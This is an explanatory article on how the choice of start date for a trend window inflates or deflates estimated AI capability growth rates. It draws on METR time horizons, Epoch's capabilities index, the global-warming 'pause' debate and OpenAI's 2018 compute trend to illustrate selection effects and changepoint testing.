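# Choosing the start date of an AI progress trend after a surprising release

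## What is a trend window, and how much does its start date matter?

To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers usually plot each model's score against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. The trend window is the range of release dates they include. It normally ends at the present, so the main choice is when it starts. Two analysts using the same organisation's measurements can report that AI capabilities double every seven months or every three months because they chose different start dates. The difference matters because people use these rates to estimate when AI systems will manage tasks that take a skilled person weeks or months.

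### Two measures of progress

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each. For every model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the time t that a human needs:

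p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it determines the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

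Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Single benchmarks stop being informative once models approach full marks, so the index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts the original GPT-4 at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162. Analysts fit a line directly to these scores and state its slope in points per year, so the ECI has no doubling time. Epoch sees a break in the trend in September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared, and puts the pace since then at 14 points a year.

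### From scores to a doubling time

Trend lines usually include only frontier models, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. Developers release small and cheap models alongside their best ones, so an average over all of them would track product strategy as much as capability. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, counts as a frontier model in METR's table of January 2026, where it has the longest horizon, but not on the ECI, where Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored three points higher. Under this rule, Epoch's line since September 2024 uses only 13 of the well over a hundred models in its table. The rule also slightly favours lucky scores, since a model is more likely to set a record if its result came out too high by chance.

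Time horizons run from seconds to many hours, and on an ordinary axis everything before 2025 would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

A least-squares fit uses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the date is in days, b is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/b days.

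In METR's January 2026 table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, which gives a doubling time of 151 days. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Starting from that model still gives about 6.5 doublings, but in only 749 days, so the doubling time drops to 116 days. It drops because the later start leaves out eight months in which the frontier hardly moved on this measure.

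A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. For example, o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI when Epoch's line stood at 141.0, so its residual was 1.7. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing special happened, which here usually means that one straight line describes the whole period. The p-value is the probability of getting data that depart from the null hypothesis at least as much as the real data do, if the null hypothesis were true.

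Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days for 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. Every resample used the same models and start date, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of window.

A new model that lands well above the trend line may be a sign of a kink or a jump, or it may be an outlier. In a kink, growth becomes faster from some date onward. In a jump, the level shifts up once and growth continues at its old rate. An outlier is a single model that scores high because of luck in the measurement or some peculiarity of the model, and its successors fall back to the old line. With a doubling time of 200 days, a jump that doubles the horizon puts the field 200 days ahead of the old trend and keeps it there, while after a kink the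 lead keeps growing. On the day of the release, the data look the same in all three cases, and a line that starts late enough will be steep in each of them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was one such case. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours), twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper bound on its ability. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact.

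### What moving the start date does

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and published doubling times for three windows on both suites. Brackets show METR's confidence intervals. The growth columns are calculated from the new-suite doubling times as 2^(D / doubling time), where D is the number of days.

| Window starts in | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
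|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 302-fold |

Differences in doubling time compound, so forecasts diverge more than the doubling times suggest. The 2024 start gives a doubling time a little under half that of the 2019 start, but it implies 23 times as much growth after two years. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, the three rates give a frontier horizon in November 2027 of about 70 hours, 255 hours or 1,600 hours. In working time, that is less than two weeks, a little over six weeks, or nearly ten months.

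Changing the task suite also shortened the doubling time, but by less than changing the start date did. The new suite shortened it by about a fifth for the window starting in 2023. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 on the new suite shortened it by 55%. METR's interval for the 2023 start excludes both the 196.5 days from the 2019 start and the 88.6 days from the 2024 start, and METR gave no interval for the 2024 start. The 196.5-day figure combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not run on the new suite, with new estimates for the other models.

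If the horizon had grown at a constant rate and METR had measured it perfectly, the three windows would give the same growth rate. They may differ because growth sped up, or because of noise, which affects short windows more. A least-squares slope is less certain when it is fitted to fewer points or to dates that are closer together, and a short window has both problems. Halving a window of evenly spaced points multiplies the typical error of the slope by about 2.8 (√2 for half as many points, times 2 for half the spread of dates).

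The last point in a short window also strongly affects the fitted trend. Suppose frontier points are 100 days apart, the true doubling time is 200 days, and every point is exactly on the trend line except the newest, which is twice its trend value. A fit to the last twelve points gives a doubling time of 186 days, while a fit to the last six gives 156. In the six-point fit, one surprising model shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a fifth, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

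Errors in the horizons can leave the slope almost unchanged. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, every point moves up the logarithmic scale by the same distance, so the slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, the doubling time could change, but the author lacked the data to test this.

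An error that grows with capability, by contrast, changes the trend's slope. METR corrected one in March 2026. Its curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep curves, which tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to a note on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The January figures in the table predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it affects the trend more in a window with seven doublings than in one with twelve.

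The correction did not overturn the longer-window figures. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file with data up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole period and about 129 days since 2023. In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the plot with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's report on the new plot, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), described the original one as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the figure for a window that starts in 2023. The 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months, for a window that starts in 2019. A reader who sees only "every four months" cannot tell which window it comes from.

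### The 2024 speed-up in METR's first paper

METR had noticed the faster recent trend well before January 2026, writing in the abstract of the March 2025 paper that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Kwa and colleagues had run into the start-date problem while they were still exploring. Their early data covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and included no tasks shorter than a minute. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the horizon doubled about every six months, but when they kept only the 2024 models, it doubled about every three. They judged that no extrapolation from so short a span would be robust, so they decided to lengthen the window. Older models scored zero on every task in the suite, so the team wrote 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds each, on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could sometimes succeed. This extended the trend back to 2019 and produced the 212-day doubling time, which was fairly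 close to the 191 days they got from 2023–2025 models without the short tasks.

Kwa and colleagues included the possible speed-up as a caveat. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line. The paper called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise", although it remained under changes in method such as a different way of scoring the tasks. A fit to the 2024 models on the full suite gave a doubling time of 104 days. Kwa and colleagues also used the 2024–2025 trend to forecast when AI would handle month-long tasks. This forecast put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, while the full window gave a central estimate of late 2029. They said they had much less confidence in the faster trend because only six models fell within its time span.

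## What goes wrong when the start date is chosen after a surprise?

After a model scores far above the trend, analysts often fit a new line through recent releases only, which is usually steeper than the old one. Refitting at this point tends to give a steeper line even if the pace of progress hasn't changed, though it may have. This happens because a single high point strongly tilts a short line, analysts refit just when the newest error is likely to be positive, and they can choose among many start dates.

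### How far one point can tilt a line

Suppose that n frontier models came out at equal intervals and that all of them lie exactly on a straight line on the logarithmic scale, except the newest, which lies a distance d above it. The least-squares slope then rises, per interval, by

6d / (n(n + 1))

This follows because raising any one point by d changes the slope by d times that point's distance from the middle date, divided by the sum of the squared distances of all the dates from the middle. For the last of n evenly spaced dates, the distance is (n − 1)/2 and the sum is n(n² − 1)/12. The first and last points are farthest from the middle, so they have the most leverage, or power to move the line. As the window gets longer, the last point's effect on the slope shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of points.

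Suppose models are released every three months and the true doubling time is six months, so the trend rises by half a doubling per release. The newest model is one doubling above trend. Fitting a line to only the last four points raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.8 doublings per release, which shortens the estimated doubling time from six months to 3.75.

| Points in the window | Slope (doublings per release) | Fitted doubling time | Forecast for one year later, as a multiple of the true trend |
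|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.75 months | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 4.7 months | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 5.4 months | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 5.8 months | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that the surprise was an outlier and that later models return to the old trend. In that case, the four-point forecast is too high because its line is already 0.7 of a doubling too high on the day of the newest release and then climbs too steeply for a year, which adds another 1.2 doublings. The refit also makes the surprise hard to see. The newest model is only 0.3 of a doubling above the new line, so on the chart it looks like an ordinary part of a fast trend.

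A low first point has the same effect as a high last one. If the first of the four models lies half a doubling below the trend, the slope rises by another 0.15 and the doubling time falls to 3.2 months. Analysts get a low first point when they start the window at the end of a lull, for example at the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

An error of one doubling is small by the standards of recent measurements. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.7 doublings wide.

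### Refitting at the moment of surprise

If analysts refitted the line after every release, these errors would roughly cancel out over time, since the newest point would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. If they refit only after a surprise, the errors no longer cancel out. Suppose that models scatter around a constant trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and that an analyst refits only when the newest model is more than one standard deviation above the trend. About one release in six meets this condition. These releases are on average 0.76 of a doubling above the trend, and the average slope of a four-point fit then corresponds to a doubling time of 4.1 months, although the true doubling time is six months.

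A very high score usually reflects both real progress and some luck. The luck does not carry over to the next model, whose own error is zero on average, so that model will probably score closer to the old trend than the surprising one did. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can happen even if developers don't slow down.

Later releases correct the estimate, but the frontier rule delays the correction. In the four-point example, suppose that later models return to the trend and the analyst keeps the same start date. If every release counts, the doubling time goes from 3.75 months to 5.0 after one more release, 5.7 after two and 6.0 after three. Under the frontier rule, neither of the next two releases enters the fit because neither beats the record. The surprising model is a full doubling ahead, and the trend takes six months to rise that far. The estimate therefore stays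 at 3.75 months for nine months, until a new record brings it to 5.7.

The rule also makes upward surprises easier to notice than downward ones. A model far above the trend stands out on the chart, while a disappointing one sets no record and leaves only a longer gap between dates, which few people treat as a reason to refit the trend.

### Choosing among many windows

A significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where the pace is in fact constant. If an analyst runs m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

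1 − 0.95^m

That is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Tests on windows that all end today are not independent. The last eight models and the last nine have eight models in common, and a lucky newest model raises the slope in both, so the second test adds little to the chance of a false alarm. If ten windows were identical, that chance would stay at 5%. For real sets of windows, it falls between 5% and the value from the formula, and is closer to the formula's value when the windows differ a lot in length or use different measures.

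Even without running a test, an analyst who looks at the slopes from several start dates and reports the steepest will overstate the pace on average. METR's January 2026 table leaves less room for this because it shows the results for three start years side by side.

### Why one analysis is enough

An analyst who fits only one window, and has a good reason for it, may still have made a choice that depends on the data. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how in *The garden of forking paths*. They write y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, such as which data to exclude and which comparison to make. In a pre-registered test, T(y; φ), the analyst fixes φ before seeing the data. In a fishing expedition, T(y; φ_best(y)), the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers run a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have run a different one if the data had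 been different.

Choosing the start date in response to the data is enough to invalidate the p-value, which is defined over imagined repetitions of the study in which the null hypothesis is true. In some of those repetitions, the analyst would have seen a different pattern and chosen a different analysis, so the calculation has to include those analyses too. When the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run, Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, replied that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data.

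This involves no dishonesty, and the hypothesis can even come before the data. One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen. Bem and his co-authors later defended the work by saying earlier studies had suggested the hypothesis and they had not explored the data for it. Gelman and Loken accept that account, but they object that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. The same theory would have fitted many other results, including worse-than-chance performance on those pictures or an effect in only one sex.

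There are many ways to test the hypothesis that AI progress has sped up. An analyst who believes the hypothesis can start the window at GPT-4, at the beginning of 2024 or at the first reasoning models, and each choice is defensible. If the 50% horizon jumps, they can cite it as METR's headline measure. If only the 80% horizon jumps, they can say that users need reliability. If neither jumps but the ECI rises, they can argue that a broad index is better than a set of mostly software tasks. They can keep only record-setting models or include all the leading ones. They can also choose the scale, and steady exponential growth looks like acceleration on a linear axis, while a kink on one scale can disappear on another. Three start dates, three measures and two rules for which models count make 18 analyses, even before the choice of scale. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance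 of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 60%. The analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Several of these choices are part of the test, although they look like data preparation and an analyst may overlook them. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) makes this point in its title. The frontier rule, for example, determines which data are included before anyone fits a line. Gelman and Loken also warn against picking a measure afterwards on the grounds that the one with the significant result is probably the least noisy. This may be true, but a conclusion that rests on that measure alone still overstates the evidence.

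Analysis choices that depend on the data can also make a result less dramatic. Kwa and colleagues had a good reason to lengthen METR's first window, and the longer window gave a slower trend, but they chose it after seeing the data.

The forks do more harm when the data are noisy. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem if real differences were large, samples were large and measurement errors were small. AI trends since 2024 may show large real differences, but they don't have large samples or small measurement errors. Kwa and colleagues fitted their fast trend to six models, and Epoch's line since September 2024 uses 13.

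### The warming pause

Climate scientists have argued over this problem for longer, with more data. In the 2000s and 2010s, many writers claimed that global warming had paused, often counting from 1998. That year was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. A high first point lowers a trend's slope, just as a low one raises it. In a 15-year window, a first year 0.2 °C above the trend lowers the slope by 0.005 °C a year, more than a quarter of the long-run rate. According to Risbey (2018), more than two hundred articles in the climate literature discussed the pause, commonly by calculating a trend over a decade or two and comparing it with something else.

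A 2016 paper claimed that warming was significantly slower in 2001–2014 than in 1972–2000. In *Global temperature evolution* (2017), Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill tested how surprising this slow period was. They generated 10,000 artificial 43-year records, each with the earlier period's trend of 0.017 °C a year held constant and random scatter of 0.10 °C around it. They then counted how many records contained at least one 14-year stretch with warming as slow as in 2001–2014.

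For HadCRUT4, a British temperature record with a large gap in the Arctic, 31% of the artificial records contained at least one 14-year window with a trend as slow as the observed one. For NASA's GISTEMP record, which fills in the Arctic, 73% did. The chance of finding so slow a trend in a single window picked at random was under 2% for HadCRUT4 and under 10% for GISTEMP. But people had picked this window because it was slow. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare this to rolling two dice until they show a pair of ones and then concluding that the dice are loaded.

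A 43-year record contains 30 overlapping windows of 14 years. If the windows were independent, a result with a 2% chance of appearing in any single window would have a 45% chance of appearing in at least one, and a 10% chance would grow to 96%. In the simulations, overlap reduced these figures to 31% and 73%, still many times the chance for a single window. Even these are too low, because the simulations fixed the window length at 14 years, which people had also chosen afterwards.

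Many analysts also made the slowdown look more convincing by mistakenly fitting separate lines to the two periods without requiring them to meet. This lets the level change as well as the slope, and comparing only the slopes does not account for that extra freedom. A test that did account for it gave a p-value of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for the record from the US agency NOAA, before any correction for the choice of date. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet in 2001, no record gave even 80% confidence in a change. The same caution applies to an AI chart on which the recent line starts above the end of the old one.

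By 2017 the public debate had reversed, because 2014, 2015 and 2016 had each set a heat record. Rahmstorf and colleagues treated this surprise in the same way and found no change in trend after 1980 in any of five temperature records. They expected 2017 to be cooler because the latest El Niño had ended.

Global temperature set another record in 2023. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted a model to the data up to 2022 and used it to predict 2023. The observed temperature was above the 99th percentile of the prediction in all four datasets they used. Yet one very unusual year was not enough to establish a new slope. When they searched the full series for a change in the warming rate, and allowed for the number of points at which one could have started, they found none after the 1970s. They also tested for a change in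 either direction, because deciding to test only for an increase after seeing data that suggested one would overstate the result's significance.

### OpenAI's compute trend

In an older case from AI research, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. The trend in the underlying analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in 2012 on two graphics cards in less than a week, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. In between, OpenAI included well-known systems that had used a lot of computation for their time and for which enough detail had been published to make an estimate. OpenAI said the trend could continue for several more years, although cost would eventually limit it.

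Over the next few years, training computation fell far below the trend line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a later analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 500-fold in the roughly two and a half years between them.

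OpenAI based its estimate on 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123, dating from 1952 to 2022, and found that training computation had doubled every 5.7 months since 2012, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. Starting in 2010 instead gave 5.6 months, so the start date hardly mattered with that much data. They also proposed a reason for OpenAI's faster figure. Around late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few large companies started to train models with about a hundred times as much computation as the rest of the field. Computation for this large-scale group then doubled only about every ten months. A single trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts in the ordinary group and ends in the large-scale one, so the jump between the groups makes its slope steeper.

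A rough calculation supports this. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which take 62 months at OpenAI's rate. Over the same period, doubling every 5.7 months gives about 11 doublings, and a hundredfold jump adds 6.6. The total is 17.5, equivalent to a doubling every 3.5 months. The jump was real and the models stayed at the higher level, but anyone who projected the combined slope forward in effect assumed another hundredfold jump every five years.

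The correction also depended on analytical choices that could have been made differently. Sevilla and colleagues say that they chose the systems in the large-scale group intuitively and justified the division afterwards with a statistical threshold. When they kept only record-setting models, the trend was equally fast before and after September 2015. They acknowledge that the slower growth of the large-scale group, which had only 16 models, might be noise.

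Epoch AI now estimates that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. This estimate covers all AI chips added worldwide, so it cannot confirm or refute a trend in computation per training run. Its late start date also makes growth look slower, because it begins in 2024, with growth of about 2.5 times a year, and leaves out 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold. Counting from the start of 2023 would shorten the doubling time to about seven months.

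### When the pace really has changed

A long window assumes that the pace has been constant, so it isn't a neutral default. If the pace did change, a fit that ignores the change is wrong too, and adding older data makes it worse. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) warns that, for temperature data, models with a constant trend can hide changes in slope and lead to misleading inferences. Sevilla and colleagues found that the computation used to train AI systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, so a single line from 1952 would describe neither period. OpenAI was right to start a new trend around 2012, even though the slope it estimated was too steep.

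Missing a real change can cause a large forecast error. If releases come every three months, as before, but the doubling time fell from six months to three a year ago, a fit to the last 20 points gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Its forecast for a year from now is too low by a factor of about seven. A fit to the last five points gives the correct three months. In the earlier example, a single outlier made the short window's forecast too high by a factor of 3.7. Which window is safer therefore depends on how likely a real change is, and we can't determine that from the slopes alone.

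Tests that guard against false alarms are also slow to detect real changes. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated how large a surge in warming would have to be for them to detect it. In the HadCRUT temperature record, the largest difference in slope was at 2012, after which the estimated warming rate was 53% higher. The increase would have had to exceed 100% to pass the test. A surge that began in 2015 would have needed an increase of 133%, because so few years had followed it. Beaulieu and colleagues wrote that it would be somewhat naive to conclude from their result that no surge had occurred.

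In 2017, Rahmstorf and colleagues said that future data might show global warming accelerating from around 2014, although the data up to then did not. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reported an acceleration beginning in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in all five temperature records they examined. They used simulations to set thresholds that allowed for the search over dates. Before testing, they subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Without this step, their test fell short of 95% confidence. Beaulieu had earlier used the same statistical method without removing natural influences, according to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*.

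The result depends on the adjustment. *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) calls the methods generally sound but notes that the tests leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment. The preprint *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (Triacca and Pasini, 2026) criticises how Foster and Rahmstorf handled correlation between successive months. Using a different noise model and a different test for a break at an unknown date, it found almost the same break dates in the adjusted data, all significant at the 1% level. In the unadjusted data, only one of five records had a break significant at the 5% level. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reported that Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was still less sure that warming had accelerated.

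Better evidence for a change doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of the new rate. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) also places the best-fitting break close to 2014, but its intervals for the changepoint model treat that date as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from searching for it. METR's first interval for the doubling time had a similar gap. The change may not have happened at a single date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out that, with enough data, a break test will find a break even in a trend that curves smoothly upward.

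For NASA's temperature record, Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the current warming rate as 0.36 °C per decade using a model with a sharp break and 0.27 °C using a smooth curve. They rejected a constant trend with both models and preferred the higher estimate because it agreed better with straight lines fitted to ten-year windows. But choosing the sharp break over the smooth curve raises the estimated rate by a third.

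## How strong is the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024?

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes mainly from Epoch AI, which examined it in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. Records on its index have clearly risen faster since 2024 than in the year before. It is less clear when the change began, how large it was and whether reasoning models caused it.

### The search for a break date

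In December 2025 Epoch AI took the ECI scores of 149 models released over the previous four years and kept only the 17 that set a new record. The index normally leaves out models from before 2023 because few benchmarks cover them, but for this analysis Epoch included those with at least three benchmark scores.

It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

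Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. For each of 5,000 values of τ between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, Epoch fitted a, b and c by least squares. The sum of squared residuals (RSS) was smallest at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. For METR's time horizons, Epoch put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

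Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom. Epoch therefore compared the fits on two criteria that penalize extra parameters, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

The single line, with two parameters, had an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4. The kinked line, with four parameters, had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0. Lower values are better for both criteria. These values imply that the kink removed about 42% of the squared error left by the single line, although that line already accounted for 94% of the variation in the scores. Both criteria treat the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is too lenient for a date found by searching. The Bayes factor of 5.7 that Epoch derived from them has the same weakness.

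*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, also found a break in April 2024. On its scale, frontier progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the paper's threshold of a twofold increase. The two analyses aren't independent, since both used Epoch's collection of benchmark results and the same statistical model.

The earlier slope of 8.3 points a year averages two very different periods. In the 15 months from Gopher, a DeepMind model of December 2021, to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose by about 22 points, or 17 points a year, which is faster than the rate after the break. Over the next 13 months, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, it rose by only 1.5 points. So progress may have sped up in 2024, or it may have resumed after a lull. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this, because Epoch AI gives Gopher an interval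 of 82 to 110. Epoch says that its conclusions do not change substantially when models from before 2023 are excluded, but the later pace can then be compared only with the lull.

### What the resampling shows

To see how uncertain the result was, Epoch AI randomly resampled the frontier points 2,000 times, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all, and refitted the lines each time. The kinked line beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%.

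| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Slope after the break | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Slope ratio | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

These figures measure how much the result depends on which models happened to be in the data. They do not test the hypothesis that there was no break. If the underlying trend was straight and chance produced a bend in the 17 real points, most resamples will show the same bend, because they are drawn from those points.

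Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. About 97% of resamples of those tosses will contain more heads than tails. But a fair coin lands on the same side at least eight times in 11% of ten-toss sets, so the evidence of bias is much weaker than the 97% suggests. Testing the no-break hypothesis requires simulating data without a break, as Rahmstorf and colleagues did for the warming pause, and counting how often a search still finds one.

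Resampling also biases the comparison somewhat towards the kink. A resample of 17 points contains on average about 11 distinct points, but AIC and BIC still count it as 17 independent points, so they penalize the extra parameters too little.

The interval for the break date ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. These were the first of the reasoning models that people often credit with the speed-up. Taken literally, the interval rules them out as the cause at the 90% level.

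The fit requires the two lines to meet, which makes this less decisive because it can move the estimated break earlier. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, a joined line has to steepen before the jump to reach the new level. In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview was released, and if extended backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit with joined lines could therefore put the break in the first half of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

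### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI changed its method and asked which curves forecast best. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another allowed a single break at a date chosen by BIC. Five were smooth curves that can bend upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The last was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which allows both a jump and a change of slope.

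To compare the curves, Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far the curve's forecasts were from the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch had decided in advance that the main test would be forecasts up to six months ahead, and it also reported results for other forecast lengths. It prepared the data in four ways, including one with only record-setting models and one with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

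The pair of lines forecast best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch counted a curve among the best if it ranked first often enough when a single observation or a small block of data was dropped. It described this method as approximate, not a formal test.

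WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, with a single straight line fitting the data best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a break in the trend.

Forecasting unseen data is a harder test than fitting 17 known points, because an overly flexible curve tends to forecast badly. But although each forecast used only earlier data, Epoch chose which curves to test after seeing the later data. The first ECI forecasts started from June 2024, when no reasoning model existed, so a forecaster could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models. In early 2025 a forecaster could have fitted one to the few that existed, but would first have had to guess that they needed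 it.

In December 2025, Epoch had already found a bend in the ECI and in METR's horizons, so only the mathematics index and WeirdML were new tests of the idea. WeirdML didn't support it. The mathematics index did, but it shares benchmarks such as FrontierMath with the ECI, so it isn't a fully separate check.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics problems. Developers can check the answers automatically, so these problems suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

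### Did reasoning models cause the change?

The best evidence that reasoning models mattered comes from comparing them with non-reasoning models of the same age, which doesn't require choosing a trend window. This is possible because developers released both kinds for several months. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model at the time, released six days earlier, scored 135.2. DeepSeek's R1 came out 25 days after V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on, and scored 6.6 points higher.

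These comparisons support a jump, but they don't show how fast reasoning models improved afterwards. For that, Epoch relies on its two trend lines, which rise by 14.2 points a year for reasoning models and 6.4 for the others. The non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because Epoch classes every later model as a reasoning model. Comparing the two lines therefore mostly means comparing different periods, as it did with a single break date.

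The slower line also depends heavily on its start date. It starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, so it includes the long lull before the next record, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Without GPT-4, the remaining nine data points rise by 10.8 points a year, and the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

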